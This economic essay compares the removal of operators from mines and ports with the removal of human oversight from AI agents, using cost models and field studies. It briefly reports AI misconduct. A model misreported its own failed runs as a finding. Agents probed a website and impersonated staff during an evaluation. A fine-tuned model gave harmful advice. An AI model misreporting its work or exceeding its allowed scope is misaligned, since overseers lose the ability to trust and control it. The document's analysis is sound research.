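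In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to whole societies. They expect strict human oversight to put companies at a significant disadvantage, possibly enough to make them uncompetitive. Some of the reasons they give are unrelated to performance. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people, but face few comparable taxes or rules for AI. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

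A more recent version of the argument applies even if agents are unreliable. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. A firm that skips the check keeps the saving, while other people bear part of the harm from any errors. Reviewers may also become scarcer, because firms that automate junior jobs stop training the people who would have become experts.

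### The case for keeping people in charge

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that competition favours AI control of fast, tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. But he sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose. A strategy developed slowly can still allow for fast responses. The United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and it includes immediate counterstrikes.

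Mines fit this division well, since companies removed the drivers but kept the people who plan the mine. One reason, which Drexler doesn't mention, is wages. At 4.5 people per truck, a mine with 50 trucks saves the pay of up to 225 people by removing its drivers, but only one salary by removing a planner. The managers who make such decisions also have little interest in replacing themselves, and Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

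However, a manager who keeps formal authority but always accepts the first option on the list has little control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires, unless designers and employers deliberately help people maintain them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to agents called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. People could use it to do research, check an agent's proposed actions, and help develop more advanced AI safely. Bengio and colleagues write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems, and they don't claim that Scientist AI would win in the market. They consider global coordination the only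 solution, and hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system already provides many of the benefits.

The closest port equivalent of such a tool is process automation, such as electronic gates. Its wide use suggests there can be a large market for tools that don't replace people. But most of the large foreign ports that GAO studied also had automated yard cranes, so having good tools evidently didn't keep them from removing operators. Scientist AI might even speed up the removal of human reviewers if firms trusted it to check agents' actions. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both systems may share blind spots.

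### Removing people without gaining output

Container terminals are evidence that firms sometimes give up human control even when a machine performs no better. Many terminals automated although their cranes became no faster, and some probably became slower. Gwern's argument allows for this, because a firm may replace a person with an AI system that is inferior in most respects but cheaper. The forecast can therefore hold even if its first premise, that agents perform better, is false. Supporters of supervised designs would need to show that the person is worth the extra cost, not just that a supervised system can match an agent's output.

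The quay crane sets the pace of a terminal and the excavator limits how fast trucks can load, but both usually still have operators. Companies instead removed the people who drove trucks and yard cranes. This also fits poorly with the idea that firms first remove people where they slow a process down. Quay cranes and excavators may be harder to automate, but in that case, which people firms remove first depends more on what machines can do and how much firms save in wages than on who causes the delay.

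Cost alone could lead an insurance company to end human approval of claims. Suppose an AI agent makes an error in one claim in 200, and each error costs the company $1,000, an average of $5 per claim. A reviewer who must approve every claim costs $4 per claim and catches 90% of the errors. The company handles the same number of claims with or without the reviewer.

| | Loss avoided per claim | Cost of review per claim | Company's net gain from review |
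|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves every claim | $4.50 | $4.00 | +$0.50 |
| Same, but the agent makes half as many errors | $2.25 | $4.00 | −$1.75 |
| Same, but customers bear half the loss | $2.25 | $4.00 | −$1.75 |
| Reviewer checks the riskiest fifth of claims, which contain 80% of the errors | $3.60 | $0.80 | +$2.80 |
| Same, but the agent makes half as many errors | $1.80 | $0.80 | +$1.00 |

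Reviewing every claim stops being worthwhile when the agent becomes more accurate or when customers bear more of the loss. Even then, more errors go uncorrected without review, so the company is choosing a worse service to save money.

Reviewing only the riskiest claims remains worthwhile in both cases, if the company can tell which claims are risky. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which people would step in at set points depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and approval requirements could relax as an agent proved reliable. The mine controller in Perth who watches about 25 trucks has a comparable role. Competition may therefore end step-by-step approval without ending all oversight, although the agent handling claims would still act alone on four out of five.

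### How long manned firms can survive

Firms that keep their operators can evidently stay in business for a long time. In 2025, 32 years after the first automated terminal opened, only 9% of the world's main container terminals were automated. Antwerp has remained a close rival of Rotterdam for three decades despite a very different level of automation, and Auckland abandoned its automation project.

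Los Angeles and Long Beach provide some counterevidence. If the union-funded study is right, the two automated terminals there grew mostly by taking cargo from neighbouring manned terminals. But the automated terminals had also expanded, and paid hours at the conventional terminals still rose.

The survival of manned terminals doesn't show what would happen if AI agents were clearly better, because an automated terminal that is no faster or cheaper than its neighbours can't drive them out of business. Automation has raised productivity more clearly in mines, but iron ore mines mostly sell at a world price and hardly compete for individual customers. Neither industry is a test of the forecast in a market where one method is far better and customers can easily switch.

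In such a market, a firm's survival would depend on how the cost of supervision compares with its profit margin. Suppose a supervised firm sells a service for $100 at a $10 profit. An unsupervised rival saves $4 on supervision and cuts its price by the same amount. The supervised firm can match the new price and still make $6. But if supervision costs $15 and the rival cuts its price by that much, the supervised firm would lose $5 on every sale by matching it.

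Slow adoption can also speed up suddenly. In China, the number of autonomous and autonomous-ready haul trucks rose nearly sevenfold in the two years to July 2026. A low industry average can hide near-complete removal of human operators at one company, such as Rio Tinto in the Pilbara.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Port automation supports this criticism, since a consultant told The Loadstar that the payback on automation projects had barely changed in ten years. But the growth in China shows that adoption can speed up after a long slow period.

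### A model in which firms automate on cost alone

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show how competing firms could automate too much. In their baseline model, a task yields the same output whether a person or AI does it, and firms automate only because AI is cheaper. Workers who lose their jobs then spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry. The firm that dismissed them bears only a small part of that loss, so it has too little reason to limit automation.

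With the paper's illustrative values and a wage of $100 per task, AI does a task for $30, saving the firm $70. The worker replaces 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task reduces the industry's sales by $35 ($100 × 0.7 × 0.5). If there are seven equal firms, the firm that automates the task loses $5 of those sales and the other six lose $30 between them.

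Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose the extra cost of fitting AI into the firm's work rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until this cost reaches $65, which is the $70 saving minus its own $5 share of the lost sales. It therefore automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 loss and stop at 35%. In general,

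share automated by each firm = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

share that maximises the firms' joint profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the industry's lost sales per task, *N* the number of firms, and *k* the cost of fitting in AI for the hardest task. A monopolist would stop at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss itself. Two firms would automate 52.5% of their tasks, and a very large number of firms would automate 70%.

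Owners lose from this as well as workers. Compared with no automation, automating 35% of tasks raises each firm's profit by about $6.10 per task, averaged over all its tasks, while automating 65% raises it by only about $1.60. But a firm that automated less on its own would still suffer from its rivals' layoffs and would miss some of the savings, so a voluntary agreement wouldn't last.

In the baseline model, each firm's best choice is 65% automation, whatever the other firms do. A manager could therefore truthfully say that automated rivals had no influence on the decision, even though competition had led to too much automation. The low score for automated rivals in the port survey is compatible with this model, and counts more against forecasts in which firms automate because they fear losing customers.

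Rivals matter more when AI also raises output, as the paper's Proposition 6 shows. A firm that automates more than its rivals can then sell more and take a larger share of the industry's revenue. But its rivals also automate more, so every firm's share ends up where it started. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the *Through the Looking-Glass* character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

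For example, suppose AI produces 10% more per task than a person, and customers from outside the industry spend $10 for every $7 the industry originally paid in wages. The paper's formula then gives an automation rate of about 78% instead of 65%. The rate that maximises joint profit is still 35%, because customers' total spending depends on their incomes, and extra output only lowers the price. Lower prices let people buy more, so the result doesn't mean that better AI makes society poorer overall.

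The model's assumption about cost fits ports, but its mechanism for lost sales doesn't. Shipping lines pay for a terminal's services, and dockworkers buy almost none of them. With no lost sales, *ℓ* is zero, and firms would automate the same share of tasks whether they decided separately or together. The mechanism would matter more if many industries dismissed workers at once, because each industry's former employees are other industries' customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, but acknowledge that layoffs haven't yet reached the necessary scale.

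### What the port industry expected

The port industry's own forecasts are a reason to be cautious about predictions that competition will make everyone automate. In 2017, 80% of McKinsey's respondents expected at least half of all new port projects in the next five years to be semi- or fully automated. More than half expected at least 25 of the world's top 50 ports to plan conversions or add automated equipment in the same period. McKinsey reported that the industry had already invested at least $10 billion and expected to invest another $10 billion to $15 billion.

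The 80% forecast cannot be checked without a count of new port projects. The forecast for the top 50 ports was probably too high. McKinsey counted almost 40 automated ports, and Knatz and colleagues listed 63 automated terminals in January 2022. Each automated port has at least one automated terminal, so if both counts used the same definition, at most about 25 terminals were added between them. These additions could have made the forecast come true only if nearly every one was at a different top-50 port. Plans that had not yet led to construction, and new machines at already automated terminals, could make the forecast more accurate than this suggests.

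McKinsey's respondents also expected automation to cut operating expenses by 25% to 55% and raise productivity by 10% to 35%. They thought existing projects had achieved less on both measures, so they were predicting rapid adoption of a technology they considered disappointing so far.

SCMR's *Global Port Terminals Continue to Weigh Significant Benefits of Automation, Says Survey* describes an undated survey of more than 75 customers of Navis, a supplier of terminal software. Some 74% said automation would be critical for staying competitive within three to five years. The question covered process automation, which leaves operators in place, as well as the kind of automation that only 9% of main terminals had adopted by 2025. The prediction was much more accurate for process automation, which is far more common. Similarly, a survey in which most companies call AI essential wouldn't show that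 they intend to let it act without approval.

Both surveys came from organisations with an interest in automation. Navis sold software for automated terminals, and McKinsey held a forum for its research with the Shanghai port company, which was about to open a fully automated terminal. A fifth of the Navis respondents said they were already fully automated, so they were hardly typical. Even so, 68% named high costs as a major challenge, 52% a lack of skills or resources, and 44% trouble with unions.

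Managers seem to find competition more convincing when predicting what their industry will do than when explaining their own decisions. This is tentative, because the surveys had different respondents. But it suggests researchers studying AI agents should ask firms both why they removed a particular approval step and what they think their industry will have to do.

### Where each motive would remove people first

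If firms remove people from AI systems for the same reasons that mines and ports did, each reason would probably lead to a different pattern of removal, and the pressure from each may need to be weakened in a different way.

| Motive | Where firms would remove people first | What would weaken the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Labour cost | Where reviewers are expensive compared with the errors they prevent | Liability for errors, a tax on automated tasks, cheaper review |
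| Remoteness or staff shortages | Night shifts and specialised jobs that employers can't fill | Shared pools of remote reviewers |
| Bargaining power | Small, well-paid groups that can stop a business but have no say over automation | Staffing rules that cover all competitors |
| Predictability | Repetitive tasks with results that are easy to check | Service guarantees that include rare, long failures |
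| Safety | Work that harms the person doing it | Protection that keeps the person in control |
| Productivity | Decisions where customers pay for speed | The same minimum delay for every firm |
| Automated rivals | Industries where an early adopter has visibly taken customers | Rules that bind all competitors |
| Showcasing and subsidies | Projects that governments or AI suppliers help pay for | Subsidies that require human oversight |

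A company that uses the same agent in Sydney and Manila, with similar errors and legal liability, could provide a test of the labour-cost motive. If wages matter most, the company should stop reviewing every claim in Sydney before it does in Manila. In the insurance example, a reviewer who earns a quarter as much costs $1 per claim and is worth keeping even if the agent makes half as many errors. But the company might send its Australian claims to reviewers in Manila, just as a mine can move its drivers to a city.

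Liability would change this calculation. If the insurer had to pay for the whole loss from each error instead of half, reviewing every claim would again be worth $4.50, more than its $4 cost. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare but severe failures, so that careful firms don't lose out to reckless ones.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a tax of $30 per automated task would make the seven firms stop automating at 35%, because $30 is the loss each task imposes on the other six. A basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change how much they automate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a corrective tax leaves part of the harm untaxed if the government underestimates that harm. Other taxes on AI could still pay for better regulation. If only one country taxes automated tasks, it may push the work abroad.

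Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate measurable tasks first, however prestigious they are. If a lack of predictability is the main obstacle to automation, a lawyer who checks standard contracts should lose that work before a poorly paid assistant who deals with unusual complaints. The lawyer's higher pay also gives firms more reason to automate that work first, so if the assistant goes first, neither predictability nor wages explains it well. The greatest danger is in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because firms can save money without knowing how often the agent fails.

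If bargaining power drives automation, firms should remove people fastest where workers have won high pay but can't influence automation. Staffing rules could weaken the motive to automate, but an agreement works better when it covers all competitors. If only five of the seven firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would still automate 45% of their tasks, and each would gain by breaking the agreement. The East Coast dockworkers' contract avoids part of this problem because it bars full automation until 2030 at all the terminals it covers, although shippers can still use ports elsewhere.

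If productivity is the main motive, firms would probably remove people first from decisions that customers want within seconds. A delay required of every firm could reduce the advantage of removing them. For example, if every bank had to hold large automated payments for an hour, a bank that used the hour for human approval would be no slower than its rivals.

If firms drop human approval mainly because of pressure from automated rivals, they should do so soon after a competitor has done it and won customers. If they do it mainly to save on wages, each firm should act once its own savings exceed its costs, whether or not a competitor has moved first.

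Safety will probably be a weaker motive for removing people from AI decisions than from haul trucks, because most people who review AI decisions work at a desk. Content moderators are an exception, since they may spend all day looking at violent images. An AI agent could spare them this, but blurring the images or shortening shifts could also protect them while keeping them in the job, much as remote driving does for a truck driver. If a company cites its moderators' wellbeing but has never tried these cheaper measures, it probably has another reason for replacing them.

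## Where the comparison with software agents breaks down

A central control system assigns a driverless haul truck its route, and people plan where the mine digs and dumps. Removing the driver automates the steering and braking, but the same people as before make the decisions about the mine. A firm that deploys an autonomous AI agent may hand over some decisions too, and trucks and cranes provide little direct evidence of how readily firms will do that.

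Software agents also differ from heavy machinery in cost, reliability and the markets they enter. Some of these differences make the pressure toward autonomy stronger than in mines and ports, and others make it weaker.

### Removing an operator and delegating a decision

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes agents that take a general instruction, form a plan and carry it out, including by buying and selling. One of its examples is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent with that instruction has to make choices that an autonomous haul truck does not, such as what to sell, which suppliers to use and how to treat customers.

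Agents can therefore fail by pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a mine truck's software fails through errors such as misjudging a wet ramp. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an agent to writing a contract. Nobody can list every contingency, so an agent may do what its developer rewarded rather than what the developer wanted. With current training methods, even the developer can't be sure what an agent is optimising.

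The same software agent can carry out a decision or make one, depending on the instruction. If a company tells it to book a certain container on a certain ship at an agreed price, the agent replaces a clerk much as a driverless truck replaces a driver. If the company tells it to cut shipping costs by 10%, the agent may drop a carrier, accept later deliveries or run down stocks, and a manager used to decide whether those changes were acceptable. Mines and ports are good evidence about tasks like the booking, but their only evidence about tasks like the cost-cutting is that mines kept their planners, which counts mildly against delegating such decisions.

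Companies can limit agents to routine work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment at Alibaba in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. The agent could resolve only standardised chats that the company had classified as suitable, and workers could step in when it had difficulty. This classification limits the agent much as a fence limits the area of a driverless mine. But a mine has to survey and prepare more ground before it can extend its fence, while a company can reclassify chats by changing software. Delegation can therefore expand in small steps that nobody treats as a major decision.

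### Cheaper to start and cheaper to stop

Knatz and colleagues report that, of the 31 automated terminals that answered a question about the payback period, 61% put it at more than six years and 29% at five to six years. Testing the equipment took between 2 and 37 months. So a terminal company has to commit most of the money long before it knows whether the project will work.

An AI tool needs far less commitment than automating a mine or port. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main coding tool. If we assume a developer costs $15,000 a month, the tool pays for itself once it makes the developer about 6% more productive. The company also replaced its previous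 tool with this one within about seven months.

Low entry costs let a firm try an agent in one department without risking much, and they make adoption easier to reverse. A disappointing terminal often stays automated because its owner has already spent the money. If an agent disappoints, the firm can cancel it next month, provided it still has people who can do the work. Early enthusiasm for agents is therefore weaker evidence of lasting adoption than a new automated terminal is.

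AI prices are also changing much faster than the economics of port automation, where the payback barely moved in ten years. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The cost falls 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later. A firm that rejects an agent because of its price may need to reconsider within months.

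However, a fall in the price of a benchmark score does not always make finished work cheaper. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the measured fall in price depends almost entirely on the method, and that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Newer models reason at length before they answer, and their use of tokens (the units of text that suppliers bill for) grew faster than the price per token fell. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending per code change rose more than tenfold in nine months, to roughly $19, although the changes were larger and the tools did more of the work. The price of a given benchmark score can fall while spending on finished work does not, because buyers keep moving to more capable models. For routine work that an older model already does well enough, the falling price matters more.

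Cheaper AI makes human review a larger share of the total cost. In the earlier insurance example, a reviewer cost $4 per claim, and the agent's errors cost $5 per claim without review and $0.50 with it. Assume the agent itself costs $4 per claim today and a thirteenth of that a year later:

| Cost per claim | Today | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and reviewer, ignoring errors | $8.00 | $4.31 |
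| Agent alone, ignoring errors | $4.00 | $0.31 |
| Agent and reviewer, including errors | $8.50 | $4.81 |
| Agent alone, including errors | $9.00 | $5.31 |

The pressure that cheaper AI adds depends on who pays for mistakes. If customers pay, the fall in AI's price takes the supervised insurer's costs from twice its rival's to 14 times. If the insurer pays, review saves it $0.50 per claim in both years, so the fall in price makes no difference.

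### Copies, customers and unions

An automated terminal can win only as much cargo as its berths can handle, but a firm with a successful agent can run more copies of it, so a small advantage could win it a much larger share of the market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated an online marketplace where agents could take on several jobs at once. The agents with the best reputations won a disproportionate share of the work. With only one type of task, inequality between agents reached 0.70 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean one agent takes nearly everything. With 64 types it was 0.24, because agents could specialise. A simulation can't show how concentrated real markets will become, but this one suggests that firms that keep human operators are safest where the work is varied.

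Many businesses that might use software agents can also lose customers more easily than ports can. A port has some local monopoly, because using a distant port means moving containers further over land. Auckland could spend years on a failed automation project and still keep much of its region's cargo. A company that buys translations or software testing can often change supplier within weeks, though customers of banks or hospitals find it harder to switch.

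The same AI model can process claims, draft contracts and write code, so many industries can adopt it at once. Ports automated one site at a time, and most had to make equipment from several suppliers work together. If many industries automated at once, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move to, and the loss of customers' income that *The AI Layoff Trap* describes would be more plausible. Many firms' systems could also fail at the same time, because a defect in one model would affect every firm that uses it. A failure on that scale might lead regulators or insurers to require human approval again.

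Unions are weaker in most private offices than on the docks, so few office workers can demand anything like the East Coast rule of one new job per crane. But their employers also have less labour rent to save by automating. In the earlier example, the owner of a terminal with 100 dockworkers had no reason to automate if they weren't unionised. Weak unions speed up automation that is already profitable at ordinary wages, but they don't make unprofitable projects profitable. Licensed professions are a partial exception, because a licence can both raise pay and require a person to sign off.

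### How large the productivity edge is

AI agents may have a clearer productivity advantage than driverless machines. The best field evidence comes from software development, but it shows the benefit of using AI more clearly than that of leaving it unsupervised.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared AI adopters with similar developers a year earlier. Supervised agents wrote and edited code alongside the developer, while autonomous agents took a task and worked on it alone. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to the developer's earlier output:

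| Output | Supervised agents | Added by autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved batches of edits) | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 26% | 14% |
| Releases (published versions) | 20% | not estimated |

Autonomous agents added less than supervised ones on most measures, though they added slightly more pull requests. These figures don't show which design is better, because developers who used autonomous agents could also use supervised ones. People still had to review the autonomous agents' proposals before merging them.

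Much of the gain disappeared before the software reached anyone. With all types of AI tool combined, commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Four app marketplaces showed a broad increase in new apps, but people used new apps no more in total than before. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains within development to human stages such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. With equal weights for both (an assumption), this gives

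1/*Y*³ = ½ (1/*X*³ + 1/*H*³)

where *Y* is finished output, *X* is AI-written code and *H* is human review, each starting at 1. If AI doubles the code and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if the firm then doubles its review capacity too, output reaches twice the original level.

Human review limits what agents can achieve, much as the shovel held up the faster trucks at the mine, but this also increases the gain from automating the review. The evidence therefore supports Gwern's argument that better software makes keeping the human step a greater disadvantage, provided that automated review is good enough.

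Randomised evidence is scarcer. In early 2025, a trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but many developers refused to take part in a new study because they didn't want to work without AI. This biased the results, so METR called its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. In a later METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff, who knew that people had overestimated such gains before, gave the lowest estimates.

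A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at the company with the doubling target. Completed code changes per developer doubled in the tenth month, but other things changed at the company too, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI itself raised output by 46%. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive developers may simply use AI more. If a developer costs $15,000 a month and the tool costs $856, the company gets 46% more output for 6% more spending, a much larger advantage than the roughly 10% from driverless trucks. That calculation leaves out the cost of extra review and assumes that the added changes are as valuable as the old ones.

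These gains are mostly measured against using no AI, or less of it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) comes closer to testing autonomy. It found that autonomous coding agents sped up work meaningfully only in projects that hadn't used AI before, but made code more complex whether or not a project had used it. If that still holds for newer models, a firm that already has good supervised tools has little speed to gain from autonomy.

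Firms may not require agents to outperform people. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compares an AI sales agent with the human staff who answer customers' chats on the same websites. The agent passes the test if its sales rate is clearly less than 10% below the staff's, because a site would accept a modest shortfall from a much cheaper agent. Terminal owners make the same trade when they accept slower automated cranes to cut costs.

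### Varied work and unpredictable behaviour

Mines repeat one task on a huge scale, so solving a problem such as ruts improves every later trip. Office work is more varied, and an agent has to become good enough at each task separately.

An autonomous haul truck that meets an unexpected rock visibly stops, but a software agent can carry on and deliver a wrong result that looks finished. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best two met 65% of the requirements for human work, so a person would have had to check and correct every task. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which left 22% of the runs without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

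*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because a model could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Agents may therefore take over office work task by task rather than job by job.

High average accuracy can hide inconsistency. If an agent gets each task right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five tasks in a row right only 86% of the time. Like rare long delays at a terminal, these errors matter because a customer who needs every result to be right gains little from a good average.

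Further training can also change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws. The model then advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin, which it hadn't done before. A firm therefore can't assume that an upgrade will be as reliable as the version it has already checked. This makes it harder to relax human approval requirements as an agent builds up a good record.

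Software agents can also leave the area where their owners meant them to work, whereas a driverless truck that goes wrong can't reach anyone outside the mine. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, lists three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff during another organisation's evaluation. The agents accessed no private data.

Such failures give firms a reason to keep people in charge if the firms have to pay for the damage. A mining company owns the truck, the road and the ore, so it bears much of the cost of a crash. But a software agent's mistakes may mostly harm customers or strangers, and then the firm pays only if courts or contracts make it.

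Mining companies also removed operators partly to avoid the extra cost of having workers live at remote sites. Firms don't have that cost with reviewers who work at desks, and they can move those jobs to a cheaper country instead of eliminating them.

### How checking gives way

Checking agents' work makes them more expensive to use, which should slow their adoption. But once a firm has adopted them, the work can grow faster than people can check it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

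For every 100 changes before the target, there were 310 afterwards. The number that people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, while the number left unreviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to 99. Reviews also became less thorough, since the share of changes that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

The company lost much of its human review in about ten months without having to decide that human approval was unnecessary. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality hadn't collapsed, though a defect can go unnoticed for a long time. This is only one company, and an unusually enthusiastic one, but the change was much faster than at container terminals, which have been removing operators for over 30 years.

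### Whether bargaining power passes to AI suppliers

Replacing workers can make a firm dependent on whoever supplies the machines. Outside China, Komatsu and Caterpillar are the main suppliers of driverless haul trucks. A mine that buys trucks and control software from one of them may depend on it for years, as Suncor did when it needed the manufacturer's help with ruts. But truck makers don't have complete control, since Roy Hill hired Epiroc to automate trucks it already owned. Ports also limit their dependence on suppliers. Three-quarters of the terminals that Knatz and colleagues surveyed integrated their automated equipment themselves.

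The same limits apply to AI suppliers. Suppose a firm replaces 100 reviewers who cost $10 million a year with an agent that costs $1 million. If a rival supplier offers an equally good agent for $1.2 million and switching would cost $0.5 million, the current supplier can charge at most $1.7 million in the first year. Without a rival, it could charge up to about $10 million, or more if the firm would struggle to rehire people. The supplier would then get the savings the firm expected, including any labour rent.

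Competition currently limits this power for routine work. Dozens of providers sell access to AI models, and Roodman and Bye suggest that a supplier can charge extra for a new level of performance only briefly before rivals push the price down. Work that needs the best model has fewer possible suppliers. A firm can also tie itself to one supplier by building its procedures around that supplier's agent and dismissing the people who know how to do the work. A price rise, an outage or the withdrawal of a model could then do as much damage as a strike.

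Bargaining power over the firm therefore mostly disappears where several agents can do the work, but passes to suppliers where only one or two can. A firm that expects to depend on so few suppliers has some reason to keep part of its staff, because people who can still do the job limit what a supplier can charge.

### How the jobs go

Mining companies often moved drivers into other roles, but it is less clear how many went to the new control rooms. Haslam McKenzie cites BHP's claim that more than half of the control team at Jimblebar had operated heavy vehicles, but also a study which found that under 10% of staff at BHP's Brisbane control centre had come from its coal mines. Unions asked Australian governments to protect workers from automation, but no such protection followed.

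American dockworkers' contracts protected them, in some cases by guaranteeing the wages of workers whom machines replaced. Knatz and colleagues found that none of the six US terminals saved more on labour than expected, and two saved less.

A firm whose AI agents take over part of its office work may cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled instead of dismissing people.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't may not show how often this happens. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that early adopters were already hiring more workers each month before the coding assistant GitHub Copilot existed. If they still hire more today, that could reflect their earlier growth rather than AI. AI can also either raise or lower hiring, since a firm needs fewer programmers to produce the same software but may produce more of it.

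A hiring freeze meets much less resistance than layoffs. The people who would have been hired can't strike or demand a buyout, and they usually don't know they would have got the jobs. If an office of 1,000 loses 10% of its staff each year and replaces none of them, 729 remain after three years without any layoffs. In the earlier dockworker example, buyouts nearly wiped out the owner's gain. A firm that waits for people to leave avoids buyouts, but it can shrink only as fast as its staff leave. Layoff figures may therefore understate how many workers firms have replaced with agents.

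| Difference | Mines and ports | AI agents | Effect on pressure toward autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people hand over | Driving and lifting | Sometimes decisions as well | Unclear, because the evidence covers only driving and lifting |
| Upfront cost | Payback usually takes over six years at terminals | Mostly monthly spending | Stronger |
| Price | Payback on port automation barely changed in ten years | Falls 13-fold a year for a given benchmark score, but not per completed task | Stronger for routine work |
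| Spread | One site at a time | Many industries at once | Stronger |
| Competition | Some local monopoly at ports, a world price for ore | Customers can often switch | Stronger |
| Unions | Strong at many ports | Weak in most private offices | Stronger where automation pays at ordinary wages |
| Productivity edge | About 10% for trucks, doubtful at terminals | Large for using AI, uncertain for leaving it unsupervised | Stronger if autonomy adds to the gain |
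| Remoteness | Makes mine workers expensive | Rarely applies | Weaker |
| Variety of tasks | Low | High | Weaker |
| Checking | One controller for about 25 trucks | Often a review of each result | Weaker at first, stronger when volume overwhelms reviewers |
| Behaviour | Usually stops when something is wrong | May continue, deliver errors that look like finished work or leave its intended area | Weaker |
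| Liability | Owner bears much of the damage | Others may bear it | Weaker only if the firm has to pay |
| Supplier power | A few truck makers, with some alternatives | Many suppliers for routine work, few for the hardest | Slightly weaker for the hardest work |
| How jobs go | Redeployment or guarantees | Possibly through hiring that never happens | Stronger if firms can avoid layoffs |
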